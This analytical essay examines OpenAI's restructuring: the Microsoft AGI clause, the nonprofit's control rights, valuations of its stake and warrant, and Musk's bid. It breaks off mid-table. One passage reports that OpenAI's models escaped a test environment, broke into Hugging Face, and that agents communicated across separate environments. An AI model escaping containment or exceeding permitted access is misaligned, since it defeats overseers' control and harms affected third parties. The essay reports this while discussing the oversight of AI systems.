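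Grants to outside groups are the most realistic substitute, but their influence doesn't grow in proportion to the money. Wiblin said in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that foundations working on AI have struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars, because there are too few useful projects outside the companies. Chan Loui agreed that the nonprofit mattered mainly because of its position inside a company building AGI. The nonprofit's March 2026 plan to spend at least $1 billion over the following year fits this view, since Not For Private Gain (2026) puts that amount at less than 1 percent of its holdings. But slow hiring could also explain the low figure, since the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only that month.

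### The hold on AGI

The AGI carve-out kept OpenAI's most advanced technology out of Microsoft's licence and let the nonprofit decide what to do with it. The carve-out's value depended on how OpenAI's contracts defined AGI and who could declare that OpenAI had built it.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the definition of AGI through OpenAI's announcements and press reports. The Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but a 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft's cap was $92 billion, so the exclusion would have started only when OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft most or all of its maximum return.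 That made the exclusion less costly for Microsoft as an investor. But Microsoft also sold products built on OpenAI's models, and it still stood to lose access to the best models.

OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). A financial test based on what a system *could* earn made an early declaration possible, because the test depended on a forecast.

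It matters who declares that AGI has arrived. Suppose that losing access to AGI would cost Microsoft $100 billion, and that AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving during the licence.

- **OpenAI decides alone.** The exclusion costs Microsoft $30 billion on average, or more if OpenAI might declare AGI early.
- **An outside panel must agree.** If the panel confirms only half of the genuine cases in time, the average cost falls to $15 billion.
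- **Microsoft must agree.** The cost is close to zero, because Microsoft would have no reason to consent.

Microsoft would pay up to these amounts to have the exclusion removed.

The October 2025 agreement let an expert panel decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and it let Microsoft keep its access to models after that point. A declaration of AGI verified by the panel would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and to models meant only for internal use. Those rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway.

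In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what remained. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* made the licence non-exclusive and fixed OpenAI's revenue payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

OpenAI's October announcement mentions no separate payment to the nonprofit for the exclusion. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Microsoft could block the recapitalization and agreed to it in exchange for the new partnership terms and its stake. OpenAI therefore used the exclusion, which protected the charity's mission, to help obtain Microsoft's consent. The nonprofit benefited only indirectly, through its shares in the new company.

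Microsoft's potential losses also don't reflect the value of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, including its right to keep AGI off the market. That right would have been hard to use, because declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft but also put the company's most valuable product under a charity's control. Chan Loui asked who would tell the public that AGI had arrived when the company had a financial incentive to deny it. The question could soon have become practical, since Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain.

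### Whether a charity could sell control at all

Not For Private Gain argued in its open letter of April 2025 that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. The signatories included the Nobel laureates in economics Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They reasoned that a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, which for OpenAI's nonprofit is ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Control of a leading AI company serves that purpose directly. Money would serve it equally well only if it could buy the same influence over AGI, and the signatories thought this was no longer possible. They compared OpenAI to a charity for safe nuclear technology that sells control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

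If this argument is right, a larger stake would not have made the deal fair, because the nonprofit could have received 50 percent of OpenAI Group and still failed its purpose.

The letter was a response to the first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether. Its argument is weaker against the October deal, which left the nonprofit with power over safety decisions and appointments. After the deal closed, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

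Control also helps the mission only if OpenAI remains one of the companies that might build AGI, and Chan Loui noted that OpenAI said it couldn't remain one without more investment. Partial control of a leading company could be worth more to the mission than full control of one that has fallen behind. On this reasoning, the nonprofit could give up some control to help OpenAI raise capital and still serve its purpose, even if it could never justify selling control to fund unrelated grants.

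The letter's signatories anticipated this defence. They argued that the world gains from OpenAI's lead only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals, and that the main reason to expect this was its duty to put humanity first. They added that OpenAI could help another developer instead of competing. This reply is strong against a sale of all control, which would remove the duty completely, but less decisive against a partial sale that keeps the duty for safety decisions. The defence of the October deal still needs evidence that investors would have refused to fund OpenAI if it had dropped the caps but kept its old form of control, and OpenAI has not published any.

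### How much control the nonprofit lost in practice

Defenders say the nonprofit is still in control. OpenAI (2025) told California in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the Delaware Department of Justice said it did under the final terms. Transformer found those terms largely consistent with the previous arrangement. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the deal a theft, was "reasonably happy" with the control provisions. He thought they would matter more than the nonprofit's share of profits if they lasted and the nonprofit used them well. But he wanted the nonprofit to have direct power over the chief executive, because acting through a second board could slow it down in an emergency.

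Not For Private Gain calls the power to appoint directors a significant downgrade from managing the company. That power does little for the mission if the people who hold it are loyal to the company, and nearly the same people sit on the nonprofit's and the company's boards. In that case, the campaigners argue, the power mostly protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

Another reply is that a buyer would have paid little for the old control because the nonprofit could not use it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls the control illusory because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business.

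A right can be valuable even if it is never used, just as insurance is valuable to someone who never makes a claim. The nonprofit's legal power could have discouraged some decisions before anyone proposed them, and a future board might have used it more successfully.

Weissman's criticism also makes it harder to argue that the nonprofit lost very valuable control rights. If the nonprofit never had real control, it had little to lose, and the 26 percent stake had to compensate it only for its profit rights. Even if its control was real, the deal preserved an important part of it. A loss close to the full takeover premium is plausible only if the old powers worked and the new ones don't.

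Some evidence suggests that the safety committee's power works. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models. The dates and reasons are not public, according to Not For Private Gain, so it is unclear how much of this happened under the new structure.

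A security failure in 2026 raised doubts about the committee's oversight. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating across supposedly separate environments as early as May. The campaigners found no public information on whether anyone told the committee, and no sign that it has its own staff to monitor the company.

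OpenAI has also been asked to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a stock market listing. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit's board must consent to any change that would disproportionately harm its Class N rights. The board must also give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to materially reduce those rights.

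## What the 26 percent stake is worth

At the price investors paid in November 2026, the nonprofit's shares in OpenAI Group were worth roughly $260 billion to $285 billion, about twice their $130 billion value at closing. The nonprofit probably couldn't have sold its stake for the full amount on either date.

### From $30 billion to $130 billion

In January 2025, the press reported that the nonprofit was expected to receive a stake worth about $30 billion, or about 19 percent of the $157 billion at which investors had last valued OpenAI. In September, Taylor put the stake at more than $100 billion, which was at least 20 percent of the $500 billion valuation at which the deal later closed. The nonprofit ended up with 26 percent.

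Most of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation. If the nonprofit's stake had stayed at 19 percent, it would have been worth about $96 billion at closing. On that basis, the higher valuation added $66 billion and the larger percentage added $34 billion.

This split depends on which valuation the January figure was based on. Within months, investors were investing at a $300 billion valuation. If the $30 billion already reflected that valuation, the nonprofit was going to receive only 10 percent of OpenAI, which would have been worth $50 billion at closing. The rise from 10 to 26 percent would then account for $80 billion of the increase.

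The larger percentage improved the deal for the nonprofit, but the higher valuation did not, because it also raised the value of the rights the nonprofit was giving up. The nonprofit also kept more control than it would have under the December 2024 plan.

### The tax filing

The nonprofit's holding, excluding its rights to further shares, was worth about $140.2 billion on 31 December 2025, two months after closing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The value comes from a tax filing that the New York Times described in December 2026.

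If the nonprofit still owned 26 percent at the end of the year, its $140.2 billion stake implies a company valuation of $539 billion, about 8 percent more than at closing. The 26 percent is rounded, so the valuation could be anywhere from $529 billion to $550 billion. It would be higher if new shares had already reduced the nonprofit's percentage.

### Later funding rounds

Investors soon valued OpenAI much more highly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion, excluding the new money. OpenAI put the nonprofit's stake at over $180 billion. The round had grown to $122 billion when it closed at the end of March, bringing the valuation to $852 billion including the new money.

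Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of that money, but $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

In June OpenAI said it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. Such a filing lets regulators review a company's documents before the public sees them. Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026, and by September OpenAI was discussing another private round at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

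Investors paid OpenAI $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). It now plans to go public in 2027.

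| Date | Company valuation | Nonprofit's percentage | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, press reports | $157 billion | 19%* | $30 billion |
| September 2025, Taylor's statement | $500 billion | at least 20%* | over $100 billion |
| October 2025, closing | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| December 2025, tax filing | $539 billion* | 26% | $140.2 billion |
| March 2026, funding round | $852 billion | 21–23%* | $180–190 billion* |
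| November 2026, funding round | $1.25 trillion | 21–23%* | $260–285 billion* |

\* Calculated from the other figures.

The November price may already be out of date. OpenAI's annualized revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of September, 77 percent higher than a year earlier. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and EconoTimes reported that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal projections. If investors cut the valuation by 20 percent, to $1 trillion, the nonprofit's stake would be worth $52 billion to $57 billion less.

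The stake's gains since the recapitalization closed aren't evidence that the nonprofit got a good deal. The other shareholders gained in the same proportion, and the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps would also have become more valuable as OpenAI's valuation rose.

### The current percentage

OpenAI describes the nonprofit's holding as 26 percent "as of the closing", so outsiders have to estimate what is left after dilution.

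The March round is the largest source of dilution. If the nonprofit owned 26 percent of OpenAI when it was worth $730 billion, before the new investment, its shares were worth about $190 billion. The investment raised the company's value to $852 billion but gave the nonprofit no new shares, so the nonprofit's stake fell to 22.3 percent (190 ÷ 852). If Amazon's conditional $35 billion has not yet turned into shares, the stake is 23.2 percent (190 ÷ 817).

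The percentage could be slightly lower, because OpenAI said only that the stake was worth "over $180 billion", and $180 billion is 21.1 percent of $852 billion. The November round would reduce any of these percentages by less than half a point, even if it reaches $20 billion. The nonprofit therefore probably owns between 21 and 23 percent, or slightly less if OpenAI has issued many new shares to employees.

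Microsoft's accounts seem to conflict with this estimate. According to a post on bubbles.town, Microsoft still reported a holding of about 27 percent for the quarter ending 31 March 2026, although the new shares should have cut that to about 23 percent. The round closed just as the quarter ended, so the new shares probably had not been included yet. Microsoft also took part in the round, but staying at 27 percent would have required an investment of about $33 billion, and its total funding commitment is only $13 billion, according to the same post.

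The VC Corner newsletter described a supposedly leaked ownership table from April 2026, labelled as an estimate and not an official disclosure, that lists 2.6 billion shares for the nonprofit. If those shares were 26 percent of the company, the total at closing would have been exactly 10 billion, so whoever made the table may have worked backwards from the published percentage. The newsletter's figures for SoftBank are also inconsistent. It puts SoftBank's gain at $50 billion, but a holding of 11.75 percent would be worth $100 billion, about $35 billion more than SoftBank's $64.6 billion commitment.

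### What a listing would do to the stake

A stock market listing would probably dilute the nonprofit again. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and the nonprofit owns 22 percent, or $275 billion. OpenAI then lists and sells $100 billion of new shares.

- **At a fair price:** The company is now worth $1.35 trillion, including the new cash. The nonprofit's percentage falls to 20.4, but its shares are still worth $275 billion.
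- **At a low price:** OpenAI sells the new shares as if the company had been worth only $1 trillion. The buyers get 9.1 percent of the company for their $100 billion, and the nonprofit's percentage falls to 20. Its shares are now worth 20 percent of $1.35 trillion, or $270 billion, so it has lost $5 billion to the new buyers.

In this example, even a large discount on the new shares costs the nonprofit less than 2 percent of its wealth. Dilution has a larger effect on its share of future growth. For each $1 trillion that OpenAI gains in value after the listing, the nonprofit would gain $200 billion to $204 billion instead of $220 billion. In return, it owns part of a company with $100 billion more to spend, which may make that growth more likely.

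### Who set the price

A private company's valuation is usually the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. This overstates the company's value if the new shares carry better terms than the old ones. Venture investors often buy preferred stock, which, if the company is sold or closes, entitles them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

Suppose the investors in the March round had such a right for their full $122 billion, and a buyer later acquired OpenAI for $400 billion. Without the right, the nonprofit would get $89 billion for its 22.3 percent. With it, the new investors would take $122 billion first, and the nonprofit would get 26 percent of the remaining $278 billion, or $72 billion. This risk would make the nonprofit's shares worth less than the investors', even though the headline valuation uses the same price for both.

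It is unclear how far this applies to OpenAI. OpenAI says all shareholders own the same type of stock, which would rule out the problem at closing. But OpenAI Group's certificate also authorizes preferred shares, and the February announcement doesn't describe the new investors' terms. Preferred shares normally become ordinary shares when a company lists, so a successful listing would remove any difference.

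The largest investors in the March round also had reasons to pay more than the shares alone were worth to them. Nvidia and Amazon sell OpenAI chips and computing power, and OpenAI announced new agreements with both on the same day as their investments. If a $30 billion investment brings a supplier an extra $5 billion in profit from sales to OpenAI, the shares have effectively cost it $25 billion. The nonprofit could not expect a buyer without such business to pay the full price. *Why Big Tech Companies Are Racing to Fund OpenAI*, a guest column in The Information, said the numbers made no sense given OpenAI's competition, spending and uncertain path to profit, but allowed that the investors might simply consider OpenAI a bargain at $730 billion.

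The headline valuation at closing may just as well have been too low. Four months later, investors were willing to pay 46 percent more, perhaps partly because of prospects that OpenAI already had in October.

### Shares that are hard to sell

A share that its owner can't sell for two years is worth less than one with the same prospects that trades every day. Appraisers account for this with a discount for lack of marketability. The nonprofit's stake had no public market at closing, and it was larger than OpenAI's entire record funding round. Trying to sell it all at once would have lowered the price, and buyers might have wondered whether the nonprofit's directors knew of problems at the company.

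One way to estimate the discount is to ask what it would cost to insure the shares until the owner can sell them. A put option provides this insurance because it is a right to sell at a fixed price on a later date. In the Black–Scholes formula, its price for shares now worth S, insured at their current value, is:

p = S × [e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) − N(−d₁)]

With S at $130 billion, two years until a sale, 4 percent interest and 60 percent volatility, d₁ is 0.519 and d₂ is −0.330. The insurance costs 130 × (0.923 × 0.629 − 0.302), or about $36 billion, which is 28 percent of the stake. At 30 percent volatility it costs about $16 billion, or 13 percent. Subtracting these amounts gives a value of $94 billion to $114 billion for the stake at closing.

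These discounts are probably too large for the nonprofit. An insured owner is protected against losses but keeps all the gains, which is better than being free to sell. The nonprofit also meant to hold most of its shares for years, so a delay in selling hurt it less than it would have hurt an owner who needed cash.

The tax filing may already include a discount of this kind. At the $730 billion valuation of February 2026, a 26 percent stake was worth $190 billion, but the filing gives $140.2 billion for a date eight weeks earlier. The gap is 26 percent of the higher figure, which is within the range from the formula. But a rise in OpenAI's price could also explain the gap, since investors were negotiating the largest funding round in its history during those weeks.

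A fair comparison has to apply an illiquidity discount to both the nonprofit's new stake and its old claim to profits above the caps, which was even harder to sell. A discount on the new stake doesn't by itself show that the nonprofit was underpaid.

### Dependence on one company

Nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth depends on OpenAI. It had little other income before the deal, and OpenAI reported gross receipts of $691,271 on the nonprofit's 2024 tax return. Most large endowments spread their money over many investments so that one failure can't ruin them.

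Under the Black–Scholes model, OpenAI's shares at 60 percent volatility have about a one in six chance of losing more than half their value in a year. A diversified endowment with 15 percent volatility has the same chance of losing more than about 11 percent.

OpenAI's finances make a large loss plausible. Leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to The Deep Dive (2026). OpenAI has also committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers, as Deutscher notes, so it needs rapid growth or continued outside investment to meet its obligations.

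OpenAI presents this dependence as an advantage because the nonprofit can give away more as the company succeeds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes advocates' concern that the arrangement could set a precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy. OpenAI's argument has some force for a charity concerned with AGI, since the nonprofit would have the most money when OpenAI's technology matters most. But the dependence also gives the nonprofit a financial reason not to use its safety powers. If its shares are worth $270 billion and halting a release would lower their price by 10 percent, the decision would cost it $27 billion.

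### Cash or shares

Rose Chan Loui argued in her 2024 interview that the nonprofit should take part of its payment in cash. Ordinary shares in a company that pays no dividends can't fund a charity's work until the charity sells them. Cash would also have given the nonprofit money that did not depend on OpenAI's success.

The nonprofit needs large sums for its plans. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion, or 19 percent of the stake's value at closing, for health and for protecting society against AI's risks. The nonprofit's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion, equal to 4 percent of the initial commitment, and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026).

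The main objection to a cash payment is that OpenAI was losing money and had raised its capital to spend on computing. Paying a tenth of the $130 billion in cash would have used $13 billion, more than half of the $22.5 billion that SoftBank approved when the deal closed. Any harm to the company would also have reduced the value of the nonprofit's remaining shares.

Investors could instead have provided the cash by buying some of the nonprofit's shares. OpenAI already organized such sales for its employees. If the nonprofit had sold $12 billion of its shares to investors in the March round, it would have covered almost half of its $25 billion commitment and given up only 1.4 percent of the company. The nonprofit may have the right to sell shares this way, but The VC Corner calls its selling rights unclear.

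If the nonprofit had sold a tenth of its stake for cash at closing in October 2025, it would have received $13 billion for shares that were worth about $26 billion to $28 billion by November 2026. It could not have known in advance that the shares would gain so much, and it would still have kept 90 percent of the gain on its full stake.

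## What the warrant adds

The warrant is the only part of the nonprofit's payment that would give it a larger share of OpenAI if the company did extremely well. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers. The nonprofit's tax filing lists $26.8 billion of share rights at the end of 2025, and the warrant could have been worth anywhere from about $2 billion to that full amount. Even the highest figure is less than a fifth of what the nonprofit's ordinary shares were worth on the same date.

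### When the share price has to be high

OpenAI promises the nonprofit "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". Read literally, this depends only on the share prices at closing and in October 2040. OpenAI's explanation of the warrant supports that reading, because it ties the payment to the share price "at expiration (15 years)". But OpenAI also writes that the warrant pays if the company "hits a valuation milestone", and Taylor used similar words in his announcement. That could mean hitting the milestone at any time.

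Some critics describe the warrant's trigger as a test that OpenAI could pass before 15 years are up. Not For Private Gain describes it as a tenfold increase "within 15 years", and the summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the campaigner Tyler Whitmer, has "10x in 15 years". *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* refers to growth "over the next 15 years", which could describe either a test that can be passed early or one that can't.

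Suppose that in 2034 the share price reaches twelve times its level at closing, then falls to eight times that level by 2040. The nonprofit would get its shares under the warrant if the price counts at any time, but not if it counts only at the end.

The Black–Scholes model used above for the residual claim shows how much this matters. At 60 percent volatility and 4 percent interest, the share price has an 11 percent chance of touching the tenfold level at some point in the 15 years, but only a 3 percent chance of being above it on the last day. At 30 percent volatility the chances are 4 percent and 2 percent. (Again, these are the probabilities that option pricing uses, not forecasts.)

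The difference in value is smaller because, as with the residual claim, most of the value comes from a few enormous successes, which would pass both tests. At 60 percent volatility, a right to one free share is worth 80 percent of the share's current price if the test can be met at any time, and 67 percent if it applies only at the end. At 30 percent volatility, the figures are 27 and 19 percent.

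The warrant depends on OpenAI's share price, whereas critics tend to write about its valuation. Selling new shares raises the valuation without raising the price of each share. Between the closing and November 2026, OpenAI's valuation rose to 2.5 times its starting level, but its share price rose to only about 2.1 times. With the number of shares outstanding after the March 2026 round, a tenfold increase in the share price would require a valuation of about $5.8 trillion instead of $5 trillion. Unless the warrant's terms adjust for dividends, paying them would also make the target harder to reach, because the cash leaves the company.

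A tenfold rise in 15 years requires average growth of 16.6 percent a year. After the first year's gains, the share price needs to grow by slightly less than 12 percent a year until 2040.

### Whether the payment starts small or jumps

Suppose OpenAI had 100 shares at closing, worth $5 billion each. The nonprofit owned 26 of them, and the warrant covers another five. Ten times the closing price is $50 billion a share.

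- **Gradual payment:** The nonprofit may buy the five shares for $50 billion each. If they trade at $51 billion, it gains $5 billion in total. If they trade at $100 billion, it gains $250 billion.
- **Sudden payment:** The nonprofit receives the five shares free once the price passes $50 billion. Its payment jumps from nothing to $250 billion at the threshold, and reaches $500 billion if the shares trade at $100 billion.

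OpenAI's explanation, a right to buy shares at a set price, describes the gradual version.

A report by The Information suggests that the warrant is the sudden version. According to *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, the report cited a person involved in the restructuring discussions and said that at a $5 trillion valuation "the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars". That valuation is exactly ten times the one at closing, and a gradual warrant would pay nothing at that point, however many shares it covered.

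Both accounts could be roughly right if a tenfold rise in the share price gives the nonprofit the right to buy shares at a much lower price. If it could then buy the five shares at their closing price of $5 billion each, it would gain $225 billion at the threshold. OpenAI's explanation is better evidence than an anonymous source quoted second-hand, but it is a few lines of general description, and only the contract could settle the question.

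### The $26.8 billion in the tax filing

The $26.8 billion of share rights is almost certainly the warrant. The New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot does not count these rights in the 26 percent stake, and OpenAI has announced no other right to further shares. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, lists warrants among the assets in the $167 billion total.

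Neither account of the filing gives a number of shares. OpenAI would have to publish its confidential listing document before selling shares on the stock market, and that document may reveal the warrant's terms. The profit caps disclosed at Musk's trial came from a 2023 agreement, which predates the warrant.

The $26.8 billion could be what the shares under the warrant would have been worth at the end of 2025 if the nonprofit had already owned them. In that case the warrant covers about 5 percent of the company, since the filing implies a valuation of $539 billion. Or it could be an estimate of what the warrant itself was worth, allowing for the chance that it never pays out. The warrant would then have to cover more shares, because a right to shares that the nonprofit may never receive is worth less than the shares themselves.

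The table gives figures for both readings. Those for the second come from the option formula, with 4 percent interest and the time left at the end of 2025, and assume that only the share price in 2040 counts. The payments are for share prices just above ten times and at twenty times their level at closing. Those prices correspond to valuations of $5 trillion and $10 trillion for the shares that existed at closing.

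| Meaning of the $26.8 billion | Type of payment | Shares covered, as a percentage of existing shares | Payment at $5 trillion | Payment at $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value of the shares | Gradual | 5% | close to zero | $250 billion |
| Face value of the shares | Sudden | 5% | $250 billion | $500 billion |
| Value of the warrant, 60% volatility | Gradual | 10% | close to zero | $490 billion |
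| Value of the warrant, 60% volatility | Sudden | 7% | $370 billion | $740 billion |
| Value of the warrant, 30% volatility | Gradual | 60% | close to zero | $3.0 trillion |
| Value of the warrant, 30% volatility | Sudden | 25% | $1.2 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The last two rows are hard to believe. Other shareholders would have had to accept a warrant for a quarter or more of the existing shares, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to advertise a possible payment in the trillions. If the $26.8 billion is an estimate of the warrant's value, whoever made it probably assumed high volatility.

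The Information's "hundreds of billions" at $5 trillion fits the sudden payment in two rows, $250 billion and $370 billion, so it can't show which meaning of the $26.8 billion is correct.

The $26.8 billion figure is somewhat more likely to be the warrant's estimated value than its face value, although the Times's phrase "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares" sounds like the latter. The figure is part of the nonprofit's total assets, and accountants normally record a warrant at its estimated value because the holder may never receive the shares.

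If $26.8 billion is only the warrant's face value, the option formula gives a value of $14 billion to $18 billion with 60 percent volatility, and $2 billion to $5 billion with 30 percent. The lower figure in each range is for a gradual payment. Adding $26.8 billion to the value of the stake may therefore count the warrant at many times its worth.

The warrant has probably gained value since the filing. If it was worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025 and covers 10 percent of the shares with a gradual payment, the same formula gives a value of about $62 billion at the November 2026 price. Like the stake's gains, this increase isn't evidence that the exchange was fair.

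### Speed, risk and safety

Not For Private Gain objects that the 15-year limit gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models.

How serious this is depends on whether the warrant pays out gradually or suddenly. Suppose that in 2040 OpenAI's shares trade at 10.5 times their closing price, and that halting a dangerous release would lower them to 9.9 times. In the 100-share example, the nonprofit's 26 shares would lose $78 billion in value. The nonprofit would lose another $12.5 billion on the warrant if the payout were gradual. If it were sudden, the loss on the warrant would be more than $260 billion, over three times the loss on the ordinary shares.

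The warrant also makes risk-taking by the company more valuable to the nonprofit. Suppose the company could choose between a certain share price in 2040 of nine times the closing level and a gamble with equal chances of six times and twelve times. The nonprofit's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average either way. But the warrant would pay nothing in the safe case, while under the gamble it would pay an average of $25 billion if the payment is gradual and $150 billion if it is sudden.

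If only the share price in 2040 counts, the objection about speed is much weaker. A six-month delay to a release in 2028 would matter only if it still affected the price twelve years later, and a disaster caused by a hasty release could lower the price for longer than that. A test that OpenAI could pass at any time would create a worse incentive, because a brief surge in the share price would be enough to pass it.

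According to Mowshowitz's summary, the agreement with California also forbids the safety committee from considering shareholder returns, competitive pressure, financial implications or market timing. He doubts the committee will follow this rule completely, but thinks it helps. The committee's members also don't gain personally from the warrant, since any shares would go to the charity.

The residual claim created a similar conflict, because delay reduced its value once the caps began to rise. But the claim had no final date, and its payment would have grown gradually from zero. If the warrant's payment jumps suddenly instead, the warrant creates a sharper conflict than the claim it partly replaces.

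### The case for the warrant

The best argument for the warrant is that it pays in the same circumstances as the old residual claim. The 26 percent stake alone would give the nonprofit the same share of profits however large they became, but the warrant increases that share in the best outcomes. It costs the other shareholders nothing unless their shares have risen more than tenfold in value, so they could accept it more easily than a larger stake at closing.

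OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the nonprofit to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". That statement depends on the warrant, because Microsoft held slightly more stock at closing, roughly 27 percent to the nonprofit's 26. Assuming neither holder buys or sells shares, the nonprofit would move ahead as soon as the share price passed the threshold if the warrant delivered 5 percent all at once. If the shares came gradually, it would overtake Microsoft at about 12.5 times the closing price.

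Even as the largest shareholder, the nonprofit would receive well under half of the profits. With a gradual warrant for 5 to 10 percent of the shares, it would get 30 to 33 cents of each additional dollar of value above the threshold, instead of 26 cents. Under the old structure, it would have received the whole dollar once OpenAI had paid out the capped returns. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* therefore concludes that the warrant only slightly reduces the nonprofit's loss.

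Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased with the deal if the stake and the warrant together came close to the expected value of the nonprofit's old financial rights, under the projections OpenAI had given investors. It thought this unlikely and asked OpenAI to publish the economics of the warrant immediately.

Mowshowitz does not expect OpenAI to honor the warrant, given what happened to the nonprofit's earlier rights. The nonprofit could sue to enforce it, but nearly the same people sit on both boards, and they could agree to change the warrant's terms before 2040. California negotiated 21 days' notice of changes to control, the mission and the Class N shares, but Mowshowitz's list of the state's conditions includes no equivalent protection for the warrant.

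## What Musk's $97.4 billion offer showed about the price

In February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for everything the nonprofit owned. No other outside bid for the nonprofit's rights has become public. The offer was more than three times the $30 billion that the press then expected the nonprofit to receive, which makes $30 billion hard to defend as a fair price. The offer is weaker evidence about the October deal, because Musk was a competitor, was suing OpenAI, and never publicly showed that he had the money.

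### The offer and the board's refusal

On 10 February, a lawyer for Musk, Toberoff (2025), sent the nonprofit's board a letter of intent, a document in which buyers outline a purchase before negotiating a contract. He wrote for Musk's AI company xAI, six named investment firms, including Baron Capital Group, and other investors he did not name. They proposed these terms:

- **Assets:** The buyers would acquire all assets of OpenAI, Inc., which included its residual claim, its capped stake and its control of the business. Microsoft, employees and other investors would have kept their own capped interests.
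- **Price:** The buyers expected to pay about $97.375 billion, all of it in cash. The purchase would not depend on loans from outside lenders.
- **Conditions:** The buyers wanted a full legal, financial and tax review, including an audit, and they alone would decide whether the results were satisfactory. The final price depended on a contract that the two sides still had to negotiate.
- **Deadline:** The proposal expired on 10 May 2025, or as soon as the board declined it in writing.

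The letter committed neither side to a sale. *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) reported that Musk had signed the letter, but the buyers' signature lines are blank in the copy filed in court.

Musk's lawyer had been pressing for an auction since early January, when he asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to arrange competitive bidding to establish fair market value. Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* quotes that request and his statement that the charity must be "fairly compensated" for losing control of the technology.

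Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI if it gives up* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyers told the court on 12 February that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. Otherwise, the lawyers wrote, the charity must receive "what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets" (quoted by Economy Middle East). An arm's-length buyer is one with no ties to the seller.

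Altman had already publicly rejected the offer on the day it arrived. The board unanimously rejected it on 14 February, and Taylor, its chair, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" (Metz, 2025). In its reply to the bidders, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, the board said that the new condition showed the offer was "not a bid at all", and that even as first presented, the proposal was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission.

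### The bid as a percentage of the company

TBPN's *Court filing reveals Elon Musk asked Zuckerberg to join xAI's bid* (2025) described the offer as an 80 percent discount on OpenAI's valuation. That comparison is between a price for the nonprofit's assets and the value of the whole company, and it uses a valuation from August for an offer made in February.

Comparing dollar amounts across dates is also misleading. Suppose a homeowner refuses $300,000 for half of a $600,000 house, then later sells that half for $400,000 when the house is worth $1 million. The owner gets more dollars but only 40 percent of the house's value, down from 50 percent in the first offer. Similarly, the nonprofit's $130 billion stake was a third larger than Musk's bid, but OpenAI's valuation had grown by much more than a third.

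| Payment for the nonprofit's rights | Company valuation | Percentage of the company | Control given up |
|---|---|---|---|
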